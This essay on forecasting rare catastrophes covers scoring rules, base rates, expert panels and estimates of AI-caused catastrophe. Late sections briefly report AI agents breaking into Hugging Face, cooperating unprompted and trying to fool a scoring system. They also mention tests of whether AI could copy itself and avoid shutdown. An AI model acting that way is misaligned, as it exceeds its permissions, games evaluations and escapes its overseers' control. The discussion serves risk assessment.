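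*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) separates luck from skill by splitting the Brier score into three parts. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the first part is *p*(1 − *p*), which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. The second is the penalty for error, (*p* − *q*)². The third is luck, which averages zero but has a variance of (2*q* − 1)²*p*(1 − *p*) on each question. For a true probability of 1% and a forecast of 0.1%, the standard deviation of the luck is about 0.099, more than 1,200 times the penalty. Most of this luck cancels when two people answer the same questions. But after 100 questions, the luck remaining in the gap between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.1% is still about twice as large as the expected gap.

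Luck can decide a forecasting contest. If 100 questions are all coin tosses, a contestant who always gives the correct probability, 50%, gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Contestants who say 40% or 60% at random can expect a worse total of 26, but each has about a 14% chance of scoring below 25. If 20 of them enter, at least one will beat the contestant who always says 50% about 95% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reports simulations with 300 contestants of varying accuracy and concludes that 100 questions are too few to show who is more accurate in the long run. The Good Judgment Project partly addressed this problem, because its superforecasters stayed ahead on new questions in later years, but nobody can repeat that check on catastrophes.

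Counting years in which nothing happened tests a forecast no better than counting questions on which nothing happened. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025 put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Ten years without such an epidemic are 97% likely at the lower figure and 86% likely at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be 53% confident in the lower one after those ten years. It would take nearly 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

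### Base rates and the choice of comparison class

With so little direct evidence, most careful forecasters start from a base rate. They have to choose a comparison class, the set of past cases they treat as similar, and this choice can matter more than anything they do afterwards.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) had to choose which countries to count when they scored old forecasts about who would acquire nuclear weapons. The forecasters had considered 21 plausible candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, and over the next 25 years the answer was "yes" for five of the 42 entries, or 12%. Including 200 countries each time would have made it five in 400, or about 1%. The short list is more useful to someone worried about Pakistan, but it already depends on analysts' judgment about which countries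 belong on it.

An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but that does not mean it is impossible. The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. There has been no terrorist nuclear explosion in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives a yearly risk of 1/83, or 1.2%. Someone who thinks the danger changed after September 2001 would count only the 25 years since then and get 1/27, or 3.7%. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these starting years. Even the full 81-year record is compatible, at the 5% level, with any yearly risk from zero to 3.6%.

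Defenders of base rates can point to the tournament, where individuals failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Critics reply that a new technology alters the process that produced the past cases, so a count from before cheap DNA synthesis or capable AI is a poor guide to current risk. The critics are right that the count cannot be the final answer, but it is still a better starting point than an unaided guess, and people who depart from it have to explain how far and why. When the tournament's superforecasters cut the historical rate of natural pandemics to about a sixth, readers could see the size of the adjustment and ask whether modern medicine justified it.

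### Errors in the argument itself

Some estimates of unprecedented risks come from a scientific calculation instead of past cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

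P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is one in a million, so a reader should put the probability of the catastrophe at about a thousand times the report's figure.

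One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers do not warrant retraction. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American weapons designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

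The paper's main case is the safety studies of particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk being calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, but anyone able to make the calculation must live on a planet that has survived, whatever the risk. They repaired the argument and got an even lower figure, under one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody knew that until they fixed it.

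In reply to the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it, Ord and colleagues argue that almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher. The correction hardly matters for an estimate of 10%. They also say that independent arguments can reduce the doubt. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about tiny black holes. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that, if they didn't evaporate, those made by the collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

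The formula also applies to the tournament's smallest figures. Superforecasters gave extinction from engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance by 2100. If there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is the biology experts' 1%, the combined estimate is about 0.06%, six times as high. If the superforecasters had already allowed for being wrong, though, this adjustment counts the same doubt twice. The formula gives good reason to distrust a very small estimate, but it can't provide a better one because the risk if the argument fails is also mostly a guess, as Ord and colleagues accept.

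*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) likewise argues that errors in a model often make unlikely events look less likely than they are. It recommends publishing odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100%. A forecaster whose model gives 1% might quote odds equivalent to 3% for the event and 99% against it, and the two points above 100% would express doubt about the model. Such odds are honest about that doubt, but they are awkward for a government that has to compare risks.

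### Yes-or-no questions and the size of losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks tournaments use the wrong kind of question. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he separates forecasts of whether something will happen from the gains or losses when it does. Someone can be excellent at judging whether an event will occur and still lose heavily by misjudging its size.

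The difference is greatest for harms with "fat tails", where a few enormous events account for most of the damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cyberattack will do more than $1 billion of damage next year, and that the size of attacks above that threshold follows a power law, with the chance of exceeding a size *x* proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The average attack above the threshold then costs α/(α − 1) billion dollars, which is $2 billion if α is 2 and $11 billion if α is 1.1. A forecaster who says 5% gets the same Brier score in either case, but the expected loss is $100 million in one and $550 million in the other. Similarly, a real question on whether the World Health Organization would call a new disease a pandemic would have resolved "yes" both for the influenza of 2009, which killed a few hundred thousand people, and for COVID-19.

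Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper together in 2013 but failed to reconcile their approaches. In 2022 Taleb and others called superforecasting a "masquerade", falsely presented as a way to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that they had tried to improve intelligence analysts' judgments on questions that would soon resolve, and had never aimed to measure extreme risks. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away.

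They also argued that the two programmes are complementary, using signal detection theory, which describes how a warning system's hits rise along with its false alarms. In their rough illustration, superforecasters can catch half of real events if they accept alarms on 16% of non-events, while ordinary forecasters have to accept 31%. To catch 99%, superforecasters would have to accept alarms on 90% of non-events. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms needed to catch a given share of events, and a cautious policy like Taleb's means accepting many false alarms in order to miss few events.

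The illustration assumes events as common as those in the IARPA contest. Suppose instead that only ten of 1,000 possible threats are real. Even if superforecasters kept all their skill, they would raise about 158 false alarms to catch five of the ten, so only 3% of the alarms would be real. A government might still accept that ratio if checking an alarm took few resources.

Their strongest argument is that caution also depends on probabilities. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and nobody can pick those out without judging how likely the claimed harms are. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment does not reflect extreme risks, and that tournaments are incompatible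 with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how large rare events can get.

Taleb is right about the mathematics, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that estimating the deaths in a great-power war would need full probability distributions and a different scoring rule. But extreme value theory needs a series of large past events, which exists for wars and natural epidemics but not for engineered pandemics. Asking forecasters about several sizes of disaster is a practical compromise. For engineered pathogens, the tournament's superforecasters thought a catastrophe was about 80 times as likely as extinction, while the biology experts thought it was only three times as likely. The two groups therefore disagreed about how bad such an event could get as well as whether it would happen, which a single yes-or-no question would have hidden.

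### A 25-year test

Few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites vague wording among other problems, and reports that the foundation also found it hard to learn much from a study it had commissioned on such forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues had forecasts that were easier to score, because Tetlock had asked specialists in 1988 and 1997 for the probability of events by specific dates, and the last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022.

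Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each candidate country would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation, and estimated how likely a nuclear war was. People counted as experts if they worked professionally on the subject.

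| Measure | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Average Brier score, border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Chance of nuclear war within 10 years of 1997 | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Here "experts" means proliferation experts, except in the row on borders. They clearly beat non-experts on proliferation, and they also beat a rule that gave every country the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. They were not simply raising more alarms, because when they said that a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. They still overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, as Lugar's panel did, but by less than non-experts did.

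Border experts had no advantage, and both groups' forecasts of border changes were too low on average. Errors grew with time for both borders and proliferation, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders. A plausible reason is that building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, while a border can move after a sudden war or collapse. If so, specialists in a new technology should be most useful where a threat takes long, visible preparation.

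The answers about nuclear war also show whether people understand how risk accumulates. A steady 1% yearly risk compounds to 63% over a century, and Tetlock and colleagues found that most people adjust too little for longer periods. The proliferation experts' average answers were nearly consistent with a steady risk. Their 5% for ten years compounds to 12% over 25 years and 40% over 100, very close to what they said. The others' 13% for ten years would compound to 29% and 75%, but they said 18% and 42%. This check is rough, because the average of several people's answers need not compound even if each person's does.

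There was no nuclear war, so the experts, who gave lower estimates, had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. One event would have reversed the ranking, which is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. The two groups' record also doesn't help anyone choose an estimate for 2097, since both gave almost the same one.

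The study supports long-range forecasting on some subjects, but only weakly. The respondents spent about a minute on each country, and only a dozen or so were experts on any subject in a given year. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The events were only moderately rare, at 12% and 23% over 25 years, and the probability scale had steps of ten percentage points. The researchers told respondents to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of the answers were zeros. These data therefore can't show whether an expert could distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

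### Asking for very small numbers

A finer scale lets people give smaller numbers but does not make the numbers trustworthy. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that people usually ignore rare events, as if their probability were zero, but exaggerate the probability when asked to think about it.

*Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes two mechanisms that could produce the exaggeration. Naming a rare outcome makes people give it more weight. Random mistakes also pull an average towards 50%, because an answer near zero can move up much further than it can move down. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, 95% of respondents say so, and 5% answer at random. The average is then about 2.6%, or 26 times the true value. The median is much less affected by these mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer it when a panel's average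 is much higher, as in the Lugar Survey.

Taking the median doesn't correct the error when most people share the same confusion. In the institute's experiment with the public, showing people a list of known rare risks cut their median estimate of the probability of human extinction almost a millionfold. The experiment shows that the estimates are unstable, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

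Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters be trained before they are asked about real catastrophes. Forecasters would practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds and learn to distinguish stable systems, in which disturbances die away, from unstable ones that can quickly run out of control. This training could show whether a person can handle such small probabilities, but it cannot show whether the skill carries over to pandemics or AI.

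### AI forecasters

AI systems could ease the shortage of data because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. They performed nearly as well as professional forecasters in forecasting contests in 2026.

AI has come impressively close to human forecasters, but only on the kind of question that IARPA used, because a contest needs questions that resolve in time to be scored. Nobody has established that professional forecasters are calibrated on very rare events, and calibration at such small probabilities is just as hard to test for AI.

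Organisers could also ask AI systems 3,000 questions about unlikely events, such as whether a particular minister will resign next week. Few people would answer that many, and the results would show whether events given a 0.1% chance happen about 0.1% of the time. The questions would have to be about events after the models' training, since a model may remember earlier outcomes. The events would also have to be unrelated, because 100 resignations in one political crisis provide little more evidence than one. Passing this test would show only that a model is calibrated for rare events of familiar kinds, and the danger with a new technology is that familiar patterns stop holding.

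Combining bots' forecasts may also help less than combining people's. Many bots run on the same few models and read the same news, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Threats that nobody asked about

Forecasting scores, for both people and machines, cover only the questions someone wrote. A forecaster could answer 100 questions about AI and hacking perfectly and give no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the break-in would not have changed their score. Horizon scans have the same limitation. More forecasters, better training or a stricter scoring rule would not fix it.

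Organisers can reduce the gap by asking a catch-all question. The tournament asked about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median was 1%. Their medians for AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and causes outside human control total about 0.47%. Medians can't strictly be added, but the difference suggests that superforecasters attributed a good part of the risk to dangers not on the list. A shorter-range question, such as whether any cause missing from a published list will kill 100,000 people by 2030, could resolve in time to be scored. The forecast would help a government decide how much to hold in reserve, but not what to spend it on.

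### Finding better questions

The other remedy is to search for questions more systematically. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest looking for early warning signs that are closely linked to a distant outcome but only loosely linked to one another, so that each adds new information. They also describe conditional trees, which start from a distant outcome, such as a nuclear war, and work back to earlier events that would change its probability.

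An event is a good branching point if people's forecasts would differ widely depending on whether it happens, and if people largely agree on the forecast in each case. The "evidence ratio" measures this by dividing the gap between the average forecast if the event happens and the average if it doesn't by the typical spread of opinion in each case. For example, the Boston Red Sox winning baseball's World Series would change nobody's estimate of an AI catastrophe, so its ratio is near zero.

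A useful question also has to ask about an event with a realistic chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change people's estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war, but it is so unlikely that asking about it would almost never be informative. A naval skirmish with a few deaths is much more likely but would hardly change those estimates. The best questions ask about events between these extremes.

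*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers combined these two estimates into a "value of information", the amount a person expects to learn from a question's answer. They compared some of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites.

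Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question asked whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect question could, and the best popular question provided 0.28%.

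The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about harm from AI and about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each topic made up 20% of the interview questions, compared with 7% and 12% of the questions on the websites. Websites attract questions that people enjoy forecasting, and these are often not the questions that worried officials need answered.

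The ninefold advantage depends on the judgment of eight people, most of whom were sceptical about the danger, and on their quick answers to difficult conditional questions. It also measures how much they expected to change their minds. The 2025 forecasts of biological risk give a reason to doubt such expectations, since a new panel's estimate was no higher after AI had passed the virology threshold. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether people update as they said they would when questions start to resolve in 2030. They also found the process labour-intensive, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write, and suggest asking each expert only one or two questions or using language models for part of the work.

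Conditional trees are better at finding signs of a known danger than at finding a new one, because the organisers choose the outcome at the top of the tree. Horizon scans are better at finding new dangers, and their rejected entries are an easy source of forecasting questions. The 2020 bioengineering panel published the scores for all 83 of its proposals, but no forecasting tournament seems to have turned the 63 that missed the final list into questions with dates.

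## What the record implies for forecasting AI catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked a new and larger panel about catastrophes caused by AI. The answers are the most recent estimates from a large group of experts. The seven earlier cases give some guidance on which parts of these estimates are probably wrong, and in which direction, but they do not provide a single factor for correcting them.

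### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report, argues that little earlier work had systematically compared what experts and the public expect from AI. The first surveys included 339 experts, while the 2022 tournament had only about 30 AI experts. The 339 were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

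The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists answered most risk questions for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The survey defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years.

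| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| In 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| In 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The tournament's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. The median LEAP expert's estimate is slightly lower even if progress is rapid. That expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

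The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then for the median expert. The financial threshold is about ten times the damage from NotPetya, but a single airliner crash can exceed the threshold for deaths.

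The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert's forecasts for 2031 imply slower growth, of 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is so rapid that AI overtakes people at almost everything. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Fast growth often slows, so the experts may be right. But the AI Digest respondents who based their forecasts on how hard a hacking test was, instead of extending its trend, guessed too low.

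The institute ran a tenth survey in June and July, about the benefits of AI, and did not repeat the questions about catastrophe.

### An error in the first report

Anyone who wants a single estimate of the overall risk has to weight the slow and rapid cases by their probabilities. The obvious weight for the rapid case would be the 23% that LEAP's first report originally gave as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened.

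The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer to the survey's question is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Someone who answered 23% and had the same view of the panel would be giving rapid progress a 4% chance.

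The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. Its researchers defended the question itself, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. They also said the error did not affect the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% remains hard to interpret because one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too.

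Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is not very slow, since it has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. If the 2026 survey kept that description, even the lower estimates in the table are conditional on considerable progress.

### Splitting a catastrophe into parts

A forecast of 10% by 2100 is easier to criticise after somebody has split it into steps, as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware. An AI catastrophe needs roughly five things to happen:

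- **Capability:** AI becomes able to cause deaths on that scale.
- **Access or loss of control:** a dangerous person gets hold of such a system, or its developers lose control of it.
- **Attempt or failure:** that person uses it to attack, or the system itself does something that could kill very large numbers of people.
- **Defence:** governments, companies and the public fail to stop it.
- **Harm:** the deaths pass 10% of humanity.

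Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and their product is 0.48%.

| Part | Illustrative probability | Total if this part is halved | Total if this part is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 0.24% | 0.60% (it can only rise to 100%) |
| Access or loss of control | 30% | 0.24% | 0.96% |
| Attempt or failure | 20% | 0.24% | 0.96% |
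| Defence fails | 40% | 0.24% | 0.96% |
| Deaths pass 10% | 25% | 0.24% | 0.96% |

Small disagreements about each part multiply into a large one about the total. If every part were half as likely, the total would be 0.015%. If capability were certain and every other part twice as likely, it would be 9.6%, or 640 times as high. Two people whose estimates of each part differ by no more than a factor of two can therefore differ about the total by as much as the tournament's superforecasters and experts did.

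The seven cases give some evidence of the likely error in each part. Most recent forecasts of capability were too low, including those for the virology test, the Cybench hacking test and AISI's simulated network. But capability estimates for a date as late as 2100 are already high, so there is little room to raise them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 study of people who disagree sharply about the danger, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried participants gave 88%.

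Estimates of access and loss of control may also be too low. None of the public forecasts in the cybersecurity case included anything like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of the beginners using AI reported no trouble with the models' safeguards. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one contained incident and one small study.

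Forecasters have most plausibly overestimated the number of attempted attacks. The terrorism experts of 2005 expected more attacks than came, and the danger from terrorists seems to be limited most by how few people both want mass destruction and pursue it competently. That record is little help in judging the risk from an AI system that causes harm while pursuing some other goal. It also applies to only some of the routes by which LEAP's forecasters thought the smaller disaster might happen. They most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, about as often as transport accidents.

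The record doesn't show whether estimates of the chance that defences will fail are too high or too low. The pandemic exercises correctly predicted that officials would not know who was in charge, but were too pessimistic about vaccines and emergency funding. The AISI tests had no active defenders. The LEAP forecasters also disagreed about whether defences would fail, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a death toll could reach 10% of humanity.

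So far, warnings have usually overstated the harm. The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that Leon Panetta warned of has not happened, and COVID-19 killed far fewer people in its first two years than the fictional virus in the Event 201 exercise. However, a few enormous events can account for most of the damage, so a run of smaller ones is poor evidence of how bad the largest could be.

The chain has its own weakness, because its parts affect one another. Assuming rapid progress raised the median LEAP expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 fivefold. Greater capability can hardly explain that, since AI may well reach a dangerous level before 2100 with or without rapid progress. If the whole increase came equally from access, attempts and failed defences, each would have to be about 1.7 times as likely (1.7³ ≈ 5). This fits the forecasters' written reasons, in which optimists and pessimists agreed that fast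 progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Someone who estimated each part separately for an average world would miss that the parts rise together, and would underestimate the total risk.

This kind of risk modelling is new. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, identifies unsolved problems in structuring the models, getting numerical estimates from experts and checking the results.

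### Whether to cut the estimates or raise them

One reading of the record is that experts overestimate the risk of catastrophe, so their estimates should be lowered. The median respondent to Lugar's survey expected six new nuclear states within twenty years, and there was one. Dividing LEAP's 10% estimate by the same factor of six would give 1.7%.

That calculation is too broad, because it takes a correction from forecasts about governments building bombs and applies it to every route by which AI might kill people. The usual explanations for the overestimates also fit LEAP less well. Terrorism experts may have worried more than most because worried people enter that field, but most LEAP experts are not specialists in catastrophe. The superforecasters, who were not chosen for their interest in AI, gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did. The case for lowering the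 forecasts is strongest for the risk from deliberate attacks, but even there, the years without the predicted attacks came before AI could help attackers much.

The opposite reading is that forecasters underestimate AI progress, so estimates should rise. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

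| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
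| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two rows were higher than most people's but still too low. This was partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often forecast a value between the old trend and the new one. Todd also admits treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when the same rate of progress would double 10% to 20%.

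Todd's scoring is good evidence that typical forecasts of AI ability have been too low, but "almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. They answered at least seven months before Todd joined LEAP, and most of them had some experience with AI. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of how fast the numerical measures have moved from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace.

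More importantly, none of the forecasts Todd scored was about harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters built their reputations on technical trends and have done worse on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 story, in which most of the technical forecasts held up but most of the political ones did not. Defence and access depend heavily on politics, so a good record of forecasting test scores is little help in forecasting them.

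Underestimating AI would still matter because the danger would start sooner than forecast. Suppose that AI poses no risk of catastrophe until it is capable enough, and a risk of 0.1% a year after that. If AI reaches that level in 2060, when the tournament's superforecasters expected an advanced system, the risk by 2100 is about 3.9%. If it does so in 2030, the risk is 6.8%. A thirty-year error therefore less than doubles the risk by 2100, unless the early arrival also catches governments unprepared. The error makes a larger relative difference to the risk by 2050, which is zero if AI reaches that level in 2060 and about 2% if it does so in 2030.

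The sensible adjustment is therefore to move the forecast dates of dangerous capabilities earlier, trim the part of the risk that depends on terrorists and other deliberate attackers, and leave the rest unchanged. Multiplying the final figure by a correction factor would be a mistake. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covered about a million resolved questions, also suggests caution about corrections borrowed from other domains. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that group forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

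### What sceptics and worried experts would need to see

The 2023 study was designed to find out what evidence would settle disagreement about AI. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

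Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two sides wanted different evidence. Theoretical arguments generally did not persuade sceptics, but sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems seeking power in harmful ways or lethal new technologies being developed. For the worried group, the most informative questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research. Faster economic growth and higher scores on many ability tests would not have changed either side's views much. Todd's striking results are therefore mostly not the kind of evidence that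 would settle this dispute.

Whether an evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off mattered to both groups. Such a finding would have worried the sceptics, while its absence would have reassured the others, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing in the record to such a finding. The agents cooperated against a real company without being told to, but they were mainly trying to fool a scoring system, and the investigators did not report that the agents had copied themselves or resisted being shut down. No published follow-up seems to have asked the 22 participants whether the incident changed their estimates.

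The groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed over when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

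Readers of the study argued about what the failure to agree shows. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to make a longer argument than someone who points out that it has never happened. Another accepted this but replied that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. The worried group's case is long because it has to argue against history, but a longer argument still has more steps that could be wrong.

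### What governments can use without a reliable total

Conditional forecasts can inform some decisions even without a trustworthy figure for the overall risk. If the LEAP experts overstate the danger threefold for both slow and rapid AI development, the fivefold ratio between the two forecasts is still correct. Governments could reasonably take that ratio as a sign that the speed of development matters a great deal, provided the experts exaggerate about equally in both cases. Nobody can check whether they do, since only one of the cases will happen.

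AI forecasters may make conditional forecasts much easier to produce. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists their skill at conditional questions among the problems still to be studied.

Planners can also compare safeguards. When a risk estimate is the product of several factors, a measure that halves one factor halves the total, whether the total is 0.5% or 10%. In one scenario put to them in 2025, the biosecurity experts thought a set of safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If both figures are ten times too high, the safeguards still remove about two-thirds of the risk. That forecast covers several measures, so planners would need a separate forecast for each to know which to fund first.

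Rankings of dangers can be useful for the same reason, even when the probabilities behind them are not believable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such result would exceed 70%. Some of the risks surely overlap, and the experts probably did not mean to imply so high a total, but their ranking may still be informative.

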